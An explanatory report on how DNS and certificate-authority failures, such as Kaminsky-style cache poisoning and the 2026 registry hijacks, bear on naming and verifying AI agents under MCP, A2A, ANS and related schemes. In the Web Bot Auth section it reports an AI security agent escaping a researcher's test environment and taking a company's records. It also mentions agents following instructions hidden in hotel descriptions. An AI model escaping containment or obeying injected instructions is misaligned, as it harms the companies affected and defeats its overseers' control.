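# What the history of DNS and certificate authority failures suggests for trust between AI agents

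## How a program finds a name and checks who is behind it

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names that people can remember, such as example.com, into the numerical addresses that computers need to reach each other. Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that sign TLS certificates, statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. A program that has reached an address can use such a certificate to check that it has found the right machine. Almost every website, app and online payment depends on both systems, and both have failed repeatedly. Those failures now matter for AI agents, programs driven by an AI model that take actions for a person or organisation. Agents have begun to find, hire and pay one another, and many of the schemes for naming and identifying them, including some built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A),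 reuse these systems.

Suppose a traveller asks a travel agent program to book three nights in a Lisbon hotel for no more than €600. The program finds a specialist booking agent at book.example and hires it. The booking agent then calls a payment tool to charge the traveller's card. (The ending .example is reserved for documentation, but here it works like .com.) Before any payment, the travel agent has to find book.example and check what it has found.

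### From a name to an address

In the network's early years, one office, the Network Information Center, kept all the names and addresses in a single file, and every machine fetched a copy. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987) gives two reasons this system had to be replaced. The bandwidth used to distribute a new version grew with the square of the number of machines, and organisations had to wait for the Center to update the file before anyone else could see their changes. DNS replaced the file with a tree. The root is at the top, top-level domains such as .com are below it, and the names that people buy are below those. Administrators divide the tree into zones, and each zone has its own name servers, which hold the official records for that zone.

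A name usually enters the tree when someone buys it. A registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain and decides what its zone contains. Registrars sell names to customers and pass the orders to the registry. When the booking company bought book.example, its registrar told the registry which name servers the company would use, and the registry published that list in the .example zone. From then on the company controlled everything at or below book.example. It can run the name servers itself or leave them to the registrar or a third firm, as the RFC Editor's list of current DNS terms explains. Several parties may therefore be technically able to change where the name leads.

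A lookup goes down the tree one level at a time:

1. The travel agent program passes the name to a small routine on its own machine, a stub resolver. The stub forwards the query to a recursive resolver, which an internet provider, employer or cloud company usually runs.
2. The recursive resolver has a built-in list of addresses for the root servers and sends its query to one of them. The root server has no address for book.example. It returns a referral, which lists the name servers for .example.
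3. The resolver repeats the query to one of the .example servers and gets another referral, this time to the name servers for book.example.
4. One of those servers holds the record and returns the address.

The resolver passes the address back and keeps a copy, so the next query may need none of these steps. Each record carries a "time to live", the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it. Whoever publishes the record picks that number, because Mockapetris intended the source of the data to control the trade-off between speed and freshness. The design also put access ahead of consistency. If a resolver could not reach the source for an update, it would usually go on using the old information and keep trying.

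The address that comes back is weak evidence of who is behind the name. Classic DNS traffic is unencrypted. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a resolver detect forged answers, but it is optional for most domain owners. Some resolver operators also change answers deliberately, for example to block sites that spread malware, and the program that made the query generally cannot tell. So the travel agent needs a second check that does not depend on how it got the address.

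### Keys, hashes and signatures

That check depends on key pairs. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

A hash function reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. To sign a message *m*, the private key's owner computes the hash *H(m)* and then the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*). Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can run Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If someone changes one comma in the message, the hash changes and Verify returns no.

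A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact message, but not who holds that key. A stranger can make a new key pair in a fraction of a second and claim that it belongs to book.example. Certificates exist so that a program can check such a claim. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook for web certificates, define a certificate as an electronic document that uses a digital signature to bind a public key to an identity. On the web, that identity is primarily a domain name.

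### What the certificate authority checks

To get a certificate, the booking company applies to a CA, which must check that the company controls book.example. This check is called domain validation, and software now does most of it. Let's Encrypt, a large CA, describes its own procedure in *How It Works* as having two stages. A program on the company's server first proves control of the domain and can then request certificates for it.

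The applicant proves control of the domain by answering a challenge. The CA issues a random value, and the applicant must make it appear somewhere that only the domain's controller should be able to write. The RFC Editor's *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, the standard for these exchanges, allows a file on the website or a record in DNS. The CA then looks for the value there. Under the Forum's rules, the value must contain at least 112 bits of randomness, so a guess has at most about one chance in 5 × 10³³ of being right. A CA also typically requires proof that the applicant holds the private key matching the public key in the request (Housley, 2025). If these checks pass, the CA signs the certificate.

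The CA has to use DNS to find the website or record it is checking. Domain validation therefore shows who could control the name's records or its web server at the time of the test, and a DNS fault during the test can make the result wrong.

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and companies that make browsers and similar software. Its rules bind a CA only once the software makers adopt and enforce them, which they can do because they decide which CAs their products accept. The rules change often, and the latest release is dated 2 December 2026.

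### Following the chain

The travel agent program now connects to the address it got from DNS and begins a handshake under TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current version, which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forged messages.

During the handshake, the server sends its own certificate, called the leaf, and usually one intermediate certificate. CAs keep their most valuable keys, the root keys, locked away and offline. They use a root key to certify an intermediate key, which then signs leaf certificates day to day. The server does not need to send the root certificate because the client already has it. Browsers and operating systems come with a root store, a list of the root certificates their makers have chosen to accept.

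Before a program uses the key in a certificate, it has to establish that every certificate on the path to a trusted key is valid, as Cooper explains in a guide to building such paths. For book.example the work goes like this:

1. **The leaf.** The domain name in it must match book.example, and the current date must fall inside its validity period. Its signature must verify under the intermediate's public key.
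2. **The intermediate.** It must be in date and must carry permission to issue other certificates. Its signature must verify under the root's public key.
3. **The root.** It must be in the client's root store. A root certificate carries only its own signature, which anybody could produce, so its place in the store is the whole of the evidence for it.
4. **Possession of the key.** Certificates are public, and an impostor could send a copy of the real one. The server therefore signs a hash of the handshake so far with its private key. siotls' *Certificate Verify*, a page of documentation for a TLS software library, describes this message as the proof that an endpoint has the private key matching its certificate. Each handshake contains fresh random numbers, so a recording of an old signature is useless.

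If a false DNS answer had led the travel agent to the wrong machine, the connection would normally end at one of these steps, because that machine would lack either a valid certificate for book.example or the matching private key. When every step succeeds, the two sides encrypt the rest of the conversation.

The client has to verify three signatures here, and its confidence in all of them depends on one list of roots stored on its own machine. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, Zeltser traces this arrangement to the early X.509 certificate standard and to Netscape's introduction of encrypted web connections in 1995. Zeltser finds that it assumed CAs would not issue fraudulent certificates and the list of roots would stay much the same. It also assumed that if a key fell into the wrong hands, the CA could revoke the certificate (declare it invalid before its expiry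 date) and clients would respect that.

Engineers use "relying party" for anything that checks a credential and acts on the result, such as a browser, a software library or an agent. The CA/Browser Forum's definition covers only people and legal entities. Under that definition, the relying party is the traveller or the company that runs the travel agent program, rather than the program itself, though neither the traveller nor the company will ever look at the certificate.

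### Five questions of trust

It is easy to read too much into a successful handshake. Before the travel agent sends the traveller's name, dates and card details to book.example, five separate questions need answers:

- Is this the right name?
- Does this key belong to it?
- Who operates it?
- What may it do for me?
- Will it behave?

Web certificates exist mainly to establish that a key belongs to a name, and they do that well, but the domain check behind them can be old. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, the CA confirms that the applicant held or controlled the domain on the date of issue. However, since 15 March 2026 a CA may rely on a domain check made up to 200 days earlier, and the certificate it then issues may last another 200 days. On its final day, a certificate can therefore depend on a check about 400 days old. Rules already adopted will reduce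 that total to 57 days by March 2029, with 10 days for the check and 47 for the certificate.

How thoroughly a CA checks who operates book.example depends on which kind of certificate the company bought. According to MozillaWiki, the CA makes no claim in a domain-validated certificate about who operates the site. For an organisation-validated certificate, the CA also checks the applicant's name and address against a reliable source such as a government register. The strictest kind is the extended validation (EV) certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, which took effect in August 2026, require the CA to verify that the company legally exists, has a physical place of business and is operating, and that the people who requested and approved the certificate had the authority to do so. An EV certificate identifies the company by details such as its address, jurisdiction and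 registration number.

A travel agent program could read the company details in an EV certificate and refuse to deal with a company it does not recognize. Ordinary TLS libraries match the domain name and ignore the company details. An EV certificate also identifies only the company, not which agent is responding, and the company may run twenty different agents behind book.example or rent one from somebody else.

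The procedure does not check whether book.example is the right name, because the client supplies the name. If the travel agent copied the name from a bad list, every check on the chain would still succeed.

The traveller wants the booking agent to spend up to €600, once, on one hotel, but a web certificate also has no field for that permission. The payment tool then receives a request to charge the card of someone it has never dealt with, from a program acting for another program. The Forum's web rules cover only certificates that authenticate servers, and in an ordinary web connection the client presents no certificate. So the booking agent can check the payment tool's certificate, but TLS gives the payment tool no way to check who is calling or whether the traveller agreed to the charge. Developers have to send that information separately, as passwords, access tokens or signed orders.

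Under the EV guidelines, certificates focus on the identity of the subject, "not on the behavior of the Subject". They give no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. They also give no assurance that it is actively trading, although the CA must check for business activity before issuing a certificate.

When a shop has a fixed checkout page, knowing which company runs it gives a customer much of the assurance they need. The page will probably work tomorrow as it did today, and a cheated customer knows whom to sue. A booking agent driven by an AI model is less predictable. Even if its operator is honest and its certificate is valid, it can misread "three nights" or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a hotel's description.

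## How AI agents are named, listed and identified today

The owner of book.example can now register or describe its booking agent in several places, and most of them start from the domain name. None covers all five questions of trust, so developers have to combine them.

### The MCP registry

MCP is a protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, in December 2025. The official registry, a public list of servers, opened as a preview in September 2025.

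Each entry's name begins with a namespace, often a domain name written backwards. The booking company could publish a server as example.book/reservations. To claim that namespace, the company creates a key pair, puts the public key in a DNS record or a file on its website, and signs the current time with the private key. The registry fetches the public key, verifies the signature and lets the company publish under example.book. A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub, the code-hosting site, and use a namespace such as io.github.maria. Anyone who takes over that GitHub account can then publish under its namespace.

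The registry stores descriptions and download locations, while the code is usually hosted on a package site such as npm. The registry therefore checks that the package contains the matching server name, which stops publishers from listing someone else's package as their own. It does not check what the code does, so a malicious server can have a valid namespace.

### Agent cards under A2A

Agents use A2A to give each other work. Google released it in April 2025, the Linux Foundation took it over that June, and version 1.0 came out in early 2026. Each agent has a file called an agent card, usually at /.well-known/agent-card.json on its own domain, which lists the agent's address, skills and accepted login methods.

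If the travel agent fetches the card directly from book.example, TLS shows that the card came from that domain. TLS doesn't show this for a copy in someone else's directory, so operators have been able to sign their cards since version 0.3 (July 2025). The signing software first puts the card's fields into a fixed order and format, so that the signer and the verifier compute the same hash. It then attaches the signature and a label for the key.

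Signing a card is optional, and the client still needs a reason to accept the key. A forger can sign a fake card and include the address of their own key. The travel agent needs a rule, such as accepting only keys published on the domain of the agent the card describes, and that rule again depends on DNS and certificates. Even a properly signed card may list skills that nobody has tested.

### Web Bot Auth

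Cards describe the agent that receives a request, but websites also need to know who is sending it. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes an October 2026 break-in at WorkOS, which makes login software. The intruder took a large batch of records from one of the company's own sales tools. A week later, WorkOS identified the intruder as an AI security agent that had escaped a researcher's test environment. WorkOS had not traced the agent to the researcher, who wrote in after reading the company's first notice.

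With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its web requests. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed path on its domain. The agent signs selected parts of each request, including the name of the site it is calling and an expiry time, and adds the location of the key file. The site fetches the key and verifies the signature. An eavesdropper who copies the signature therefore can't use it on another site or after it expires.

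A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took up the proposal in 2025. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sends them. The scheme would have helped at WorkOS only if the escaped agent had signed its requests or the sales tool had rejected unsigned ones.

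### Proposals to list agents in DNS

Other designs put information about agents into DNS itself. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched one of them, DNS-AID, in May, with software that the network company Infoblox first developed. An operator publishes each agent under a name such as chatbot.mcp._agents.example.com (Open Source Watch) and signs the zone with DNSSEC. Another agent can then look up the address and protocol before it connects. The project supplies a Python library, a command-line tool and an MCP server, and the records work with any DNS provider.

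There are at least half a dozen rival drafts for identifying AI agents, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed two new types of DNS record, one to describe an agent and one to list where to find such descriptions. Identity Digital, another registry company, has proposed DNSid, which is meant to lead to an accountable owner even after a key or the domain changes hands. Groundmark, a project of the former Tucows chief Elliot Noss, has no central registration office. Its agents sign their requests, and an identity service confirms the operator's details and must disclose how it checked them.

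The IETF held a special session on agent discovery in Vienna in July 2026. By September it had not formed a working group, though participants had been debating a draft charter since August. Many of the proposals come from companies that sell or manage domain names and would gain if every agent needed one.

### Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has the broadest scope of the DNS-based proposals. The April draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives every version of an agent its own name, made up of a version number and a domain. Version 1.4.0 of the booking agent would be named ans://v1.4.0.book.example.

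A Registration Authority (RA) handles each registration:

1. The company submits its domain name, a version number, at least one network address for the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. It generates the keys itself, and the RA never handles the private ones.
2. The RA checks control of the domain through an ACME challenge, as Let's Encrypt does.
3. The RA obtains an identity certificate from a private CA. It also obtains a server certificate from a public CA, or accepts one that the company already has.
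4. The RA records the registration in a public append-only log. From this point nobody can undo it, only revoke it.
5. The RA returns the certificates and the text of the DNS records, which the company then publishes.

ANS needs two certificates because the CA/Browser Forum's rules do not let public CAs put a name like ans://v1.4.0.book.example in a web server certificate. The server certificate covers book.example and stays the same when the software changes. A private CA issues a separate identity certificate that carries the ANS name. A relying party can check an identity certificate only if it has installed that private CA's root. The Forum's limits on how long certificates last do not apply to identity certificates.

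The second certificate lets the payment tool from the earlier example identify which registered agent is calling, which ordinary TLS does not. When the booking agent connects, the payment tool presents its server certificate and the booking agent presents its identity certificate. The traveller's permission to spend €600 has to be sent separately, in a delegation token.

In the April draft, the company publishes five kinds of DNS record:

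| Record | Location | Content | New record for each version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | _ans.book.example | Protocol and location of the agent's description | Yes |
| Badge | _ans-badge.book.example | Address of the registration's log entry | Yes |
| Server fingerprint | _443._tcp.book.example | Hash of the server certificate | No |
| Connection hints | book.example | Settings for a secure connection | No |
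| Identity fingerprint | _ans-identity._tls.book.example | Hash of the identity certificate | No, but the operator updates it |

The format has since changed. Rudra (2026) reports in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that the main records now follow DNS-AID and that ANS adds one record of its own to point to the log.

A client chooses how much to check. At the Bronze level, it checks only the server certificate, as any browser does. At Silver, it also compares that certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, a technique called DANE. A certificate that a CA issued by mistake would fail this comparison unless an attacker had also changed the DNS record. At Gold, the client also checks proof that the log contains the registration. The level describes what the client checked, so two clients can reach different levels for the same agent.

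Silver works only if the domain uses DNSSEC. Without it, the client must ignore the fingerprint and fall back to the ordinary certificate check. The RA warns a company if its domain lacks DNSSEC, but still registers the agent. Under the draft, if a client aiming for Gold cannot reach the log and the agent has not supplied a stored receipt, the client continues at Silver and records the downgrade. This lets an attacker who can block access to the log lower the level of checking. A client making a large payment would do better to stop than to continue at Silver.

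The version number also does not prove which code an agent is running, because the certificate and log record only the version the operator declared. ANS requires a new registration for every change to an agent's code or configuration, and Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS monitors compare DNS records and published descriptions with the log, but they do not inspect the running program. The draft leaves proof of what is running to future work.

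The minimum registration also does not identify a company, because a legal entity number and a stricter organisation check are optional. The fraudster in the draft's opening example, who registers a look-alike of a supplier's domain, could complete this registration.

### What changed in ANS, and who runs it

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the original design as a universal directory. Its names had six parts, and the directory translated descriptions from different agent protocols. Version 2 cut the name to three parts (the ans prefix, the version and the domain), moved the translation into the developer's own software, and added the two certificates and the log. It also separated registration from search, so the RA publishes registrations and competing services can build indexes from them.

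GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, was running ANS months before the Linux Foundation became involved, according to It's FOSS. The project formally moved to the Foundation on 10 November 2026. A five-seat technical steering committee now oversees it, with three members from GoDaddy, one from DistributedApps.ai and one from Hashgraph Online. The first election must take place within 12 months. After that, Rudra reports, the charter bars any one company from holding half or more of the seats.

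The April draft, an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, expired on 15 October 2026. The current specification consists of seven documents, ANS-0 to ANS-6. As of 19 November they were at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026). The Linux Foundation calls the specification formalized, but the project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the documents as drafts under active development. A GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active" on 16 November, but the project had not adopted the change by 19 November.

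### The dispute over DNS

Supporters favor DNS because every network already uses it, it works across company boundaries, and DNSSEC can protect its answers. They also expect it to stop a few AI platforms from controlling who can find whom. In the Linux Foundation's (2026) June announcement of ANS, Infoblox's Wei Chen praised a system with "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper".

In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, four Verisign employees (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the technical case by calculating whether one DNS reply could hold everything a client needs to reach a chosen agent. They counted the agent's address, capabilities, protocol and certificate hash. Operators try to keep replies below 1,232 bytes because larger ones may have to be sent in fragments or over a slower type of connection. Both cause failures, at observed rates of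 about 0.1–0.3%.

The team found too little data on live agents, so it used substitutes. It took address lengths from 119,757 distinct endpoints in a public directory of web APIs, which are ordinary web services. To study capabilities, it took 62,739 entries from a collection of MCP servers and searched their source code for tool names, without running it. The search detected a tool declaration in only 13,607 servers (21.7%).

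Nine in ten addresses were no longer than 108 bytes. For the tools, the team multiplied the 90th-percentile number of tools (19) by the 90th-percentile length of a name (26 characters), which gives 494. It then added the protocol label, a DNSSEC signature of an older and larger type, the certificate hash and the standard DNS fields:

108 + 494 + 7 + 296 + 35 + 86 = 1,026 bytes

The estimate is 83% of the target, which leaves 206 bytes spare. The team calls its figure of 494 characters for tool names a conservative upper bound, but it holds only up to the 90th percentile. Tool names took up 572 characters at the 95th percentile and 1,918 at the 99th. The spare bytes make room for about 700 characters in total, so on these assumptions between 1% and 5% of the servers with detectable tools would not fit.

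Most agents' basic details could therefore fit in one reply. The team did not measure speed or the number of lookups, the other two criteria in its framework, and it assumed the client had already chosen an agent. A list of tool names is also little help in deciding which of two hotel-booking agents is better.

The best-known case against DNS comes from Project NANDA, a group led from MIT. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) expect billions or trillions of agents, some of which will move between machines every few seconds. They argue that DNS changes take minutes to hours to spread, which is too slow for such agents or for withdrawing trust from a bad one. They also object that a TLS certificate proves only ownership of a domain, and that DNS lookups reveal who is looking up what.

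The proposed alternative separates information that rarely changes from information that changes often. A small index holds a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, with links to a longer document called AgentFacts. That document lists the agent's current addresses, skills and audits, and outside issuers sign the claims in it. An address may be valid for hours or for as little as 30 seconds. The operator can update AgentFacts without changing the index, and a client can fetch a copy from a third party for privacy.

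Raskar and colleagues promise worldwide updates and revocation in under a second. However, their progress table marks sub-second reachability and private lookups, two of their main reasons for leaving DNS, as only partly specified. The 120-byte limit also looks optimistic, since the three web addresses in their sample record total 158 characters before the signature is added.

The two camps also disagree about how many queries DNS handles. Raskar and colleagues give a figure of 10 billion a day, while the Linux Foundation's June figure of more than 100 million a second comes to over 8 trillion a day. The two figures may cover different parts of the system.

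In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain, propose a hierarchy with a governing body at the top. Agents already have many kinds of identifier, they argue, but no common authority shows which registrations are genuine. In their design, an Agent Root approves registries and can announce that one can no longer be trusted. The registries check and list agents. Resolvers copy the lists and let clients search by capability, which a plain DNS lookup cannot do.

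The registry names each agent by adding its own suffix to the agent's existing identifier, so an agent from abc.com might become abc.com.atiagent.cn. This also works for an agent that has only a platform account or a public key. The drawback is that the new name belongs to the registry's part of DNS, so abc.com's owner has to rely on whoever controls atiagent.cn.

The prototype took an average of 58 milliseconds to register an agent and 25 milliseconds to find one. With each component on its own server, it handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second. The design would probably be slower in practice, because registration includes a domain check through DNS, and a new record on the open internet often takes seconds or longer to become visible. ANS sets a target median of under 120 seconds for activating a registration.

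Both alternatives still depend on DNS. The sample links in NANDA's index are ordinary web addresses, which a client normally resolves through DNS and checks with TLS certificates, and Zhang and colleagues' design publishes its names directly in DNS. Like NANDA's design, the April ANS draft lets a discovery record point to a separate description on the web. But ANS is stricter about updates, requiring a new version number and a new registration for any change to an agent's software or capabilities. A new index could add search and privacy, but it would also add an operator to trust and leave most of the old DNS faults in place.

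### What is running and what is planned

MCP, A2A and Web Bot Auth are in real use. The MCP collection of 62,739 entries gives a rough idea of scale, but it counts published servers, which is weak evidence of how many people use them. ANS is at an earlier stage. GoDaddy (2025) opened its ANS interface to developers in November 2025, and AGNTCY, an agent directory under the Linux Foundation, can now check ANS identities. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026) lists eleven supporting organisations but not the number of registered agents. CircleID cites a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the reference software used mock cryptography for demonstration.

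DNS-AID has working software, while Verisign's records and DNSid are IETF drafts. NANDA and the Chinese hierarchy have prototypes, and Zhang and colleagues tried theirs with agents on an Alibaba platform.

The table sets each system against the five questions from the previous section.

| System | Is this the right name? | Does this key belong to it? | Who operates it? | What may it do for me? | Will it behave? |
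|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Lists names; the user or client chooses | Checked only when the publisher logs in | Domain owner or GitHub account | Separate access tokens | No check |
| A2A signed card | Client must already have the card or domain | Yes, if the client knows which keys to accept | Operator's own statement | Card lists login methods only | No check; skills are the operator's claims |
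| Web Bot Auth | Does not apply; it identifies callers | Yes, through a key file on the domain | Domain only | Website decides | No check |
| DNS-AID | Client must already know the domain | Yes, with DNSSEC and DANE | Domain only | Not covered | No check |
| ANS v2 | Left to separate search services | Yes, for server and caller | Domain; legal identity is optional | Receiving system decides | Left to outside auditors and scoring services |
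| NANDA (prototype) | Index and searchable descriptions | Yes, through signed records | Depends on who signed the claims | Not covered | Outside audits, where they exist |
| Root-governed hierarchy (prototype) | Search by capability in approved registries | Yes, through certificates, a log and DANE | Registry checks the domain or other identifier | Not covered | No check |

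## Control of a domain name as proof of identity

Most of the systems in the previous section, including the MCP registry, ANS and Web Bot Auth, identify an agent by testing who can change a domain's records or website. They treat whoever passes the test as the domain's owner.

The person who controls a domain name may not be its owner. An attacker can forge a DNS answer, so that a resolver stores a record the owner never published. An attacker can also take over the name by breaking into an account or a registry that can change it. And someone else can acquire a name, or a server it depends on, when the owner stops paying for it.

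### Forging an answer

Resolvers send most queries as single packets, without first setting up a connection, and an attacker can send a reply with a false return address. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) explains that a resolver generally accepts the first reply that repeats the question, comes from the address the resolver queried, arrives at the port (a numbered channel on the resolver's machine) the query came from, and carries the query's transaction number. That number is 16 bits long, so it has 65,536 possible values. In 2008 many resolvers used one port for every query, so an attacker could find out everything except the transaction number.

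An attacker could therefore trigger a lookup and send a burst of forged replies with different numbers, hoping that one matched before the real reply arrived about a tenth of a second later. If none did, the resolver cached the real answer and sent no further queries for that record until it expired, which slowed the guessing. For a record with a time to live of one hour, Hubert and van Mook calculate that an attacker sending 7,000 forged replies a second had a 10% chance of success within a day and 50% within a week.

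The security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to skip the wait in 2008, while looking for a better way to stream video, as MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts. Against book.example, the attack would work like this:

1. The attacker asks the resolver for a name that does not exist, such as a1.book.example. The resolver has no cached answer, so it has to send a query.
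2. The attacker sends forged replies with different transaction numbers. Each contains a referral that gives the attacker's own address for the name server of book.example.
3. If the real reply arrives first, the attacker starts again with a2.book.example. The resolver has never seen that name either, so there is no wait.
4. If a forged reply wins, the resolver stores the false referral. It then sends later queries for anything in book.example to the attacker.

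Linux Journal's *Understanding Kaminsky's DNS Bug* explains that since about 1997 almost all resolvers had ignored extra records about unrelated domains. Kaminsky's forged referral got past this rule because it was about the same domain as the query.

Suppose 100 forged replies, each with a different number, arrive in time in each race. The chance of winning one race is 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. Over 500 races, the chance of winning at least once is:

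1 − (1 − 100/65,536)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

If each race takes a tenth of a second, the attacker has a 53% chance of succeeding in under a minute. Slides by Kaminsky (2008) show a run with about 200 forged replies per race, which would raise that chance to 78% if all the replies arrived in time.

The makers of DNS software met at Microsoft's offices in March 2008, and almost all of them released patches together on 8 July. They planned to keep the details of the attack secret until 6 August, but a blogger worked them out on 21 July, according to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators.

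The patched resolvers sent each query from a random port, one of about 64,000, so the attacker had to guess one of 65,536 × 64,000 combinations, or about 4.2 billion. The same 500 races then gave the attacker about a 1 in 84,000 chance of success, and an even chance took some 29 million races. Hubert and van Mook calculate that an attacker sending 7,000 replies a second needs 7 seconds for an even chance against one fixed port and 116 hours against 64,000 ports. They seem to assume that the attacker knows which name server the resolver has asked. With the average of 2.5 servers per domain that they use elsewhere, both times would be 2.5 times as long.

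A few resolvers, namely djbdns, PowerDNS and Unbound, were safe before the patches (Clegg, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, 2008). A router or firewall that rewrites port numbers can undo the repair (CERT Coordination Center, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, 2008). Random ports also do nothing against an attacker who can read the resolver's traffic, because that attacker can copy the port and transaction number instead of guessing them.

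### How DNSSEC stops forgery

ISC's *DNS Cache Poisoning Issue ("Kaminsky bug")* (2008), a notice from the maker of the widely used DNS program BIND, calls DNSSEC "the only full solution". With DNSSEC, the booking company signs the records in its zone with a private key and publishes the matching public key there. The resolver then needs a reason to accept that key, and it gets one from the levels above:

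1. The resolver has the public key of the DNS root built in.
2. The root zone contains a hash of the .example registry's key, in a "delegation signer" (DS) record that the root's operators have signed. The resolver uses it to check the registry's key.
3. The .example zone contains a DS record with a hash of the booking company's key, signed by the registry. The resolver uses that one to check the company's key.
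4. The company's key verifies the signature on the address of book.example.

A forger who guesses the right port and transaction number now also needs a signature that only the company's private key can make. An unsigned forgery also fails, because the DS record in .example shows that the company signs its zone. DNSSEC also provides signed proof that a name does not exist, so the attacker can't use made-up names like a1.book.example to get a forged answer accepted.

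The arrangement depends on the parent zone. After Pakistan's registry signed .pk, an October 2026 scan of 158,561 domains found only one that fully validated, according to CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*. Another 1,230 had signed their records but had no DS record in .pk, so resolvers had no chain of trust to follow.

A registry's mistake can also break every domain below it. In May 2026 DENIC, which runs Germany's .de, made an error while replacing a key, and many internet providers treated all of .de as forged (Murphy 2026, *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*). The domain has some 17.9 million names. An agent that required valid signatures would have lost contact with .de agents wherever its resolver rejected the .de signatures.

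### Three registries in September 2026

Signatures protect a record on its way from the zone to the resolver, but they do not protect the owner if somebody takes over the systems that control the zone's contents.

In September 2026 attackers hijacked the registries of three country-code top-level domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), published on 6 October, reported that the attackers had changed authoritative DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. The false answers came from the authoritative servers, so the attackers did not need to get a forged reply to arrive before the real one.

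With control of the records, the attackers could pass the CAs' domain checks in the ordinary way. Google wrote that the attackers had not broken into its own systems and that it had no reason to believe the CAs had done anything wrong.

Public certificate logs let outsiders count the certificates the attackers obtained. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) searched the logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names and found 12 certificates for seven domains. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 and ZeroSSL one.

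| Domain ending | Date in September | Google and YouTube certificates found | Time from first to last log entry | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 | 2 | 56 minutes | 26 September |
| .sl | 25 | 6 | 91 minutes | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 27 | 4 | 64 minutes | 1 October |

The Australian outlet iTnews counted 32 unauthorized certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* notes that nobody has independently reproduced that count. Cloudflare's certificate authority issued one of the 32, for a domain linked to another large technology company.

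Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the CAs to revoke them. It then used the logs to find other affected organisations, including well-known global brands, and blocked the suspicious certificates for their domains too. The 12 certificates that The Hacker News found were revoked between 34 hours and more than six and a half days after they first appeared in the logs. *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services* (Arntz, 2026) quotes Google's warning that it might have missed some domains and that its blocks "do not reliably protect non-Chrome users". Most agents connect through an ordinary software library and would not have had Chrome's protection.

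Hubert and van Mook had described the weakness in 2009. They wrote that anyone who temporarily controls DNS can reroute the checks for issuing a certificate and so divert even connections protected by TLS.

### Sea Turtle

A well-known precedent by 2026 was Sea Turtle, a campaign that Cisco's Talos security group described in April 2019. Its best-known hijacks took place in 2018 and early 2019. Talos counted about 40 victim organisations in 13 countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, and thought a state was behind the attacks. The attackers targeted foreign ministries, military bodies and energy companies, but often began with the registrars, registries and telecom companies that managed those organisations' DNS. They briefly redirected a target's domain name, obtained a certificate for it and collected passwords as employees logged in.

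The US Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency warning about DNS tampering in 2019. Even so, investigators almost always learned of such hijacks only after finding a break-in by other means, according to *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking*. The attacks can be very brief, they get around both TLS and DNSSEC, and users notice nothing.

DNSSEC did help one victim. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told the journalist Brian Krebs that the attackers had captured mail passwords from only two employees. Both were travelling, and their phones had to use local resolvers that did not check DNSSEC signatures. Signature checking can block this kind of attack when the attacker changes a domain's name servers but not its DS record, because the attacker's records then lack a valid signature.

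### What each defence can do about a captured registry

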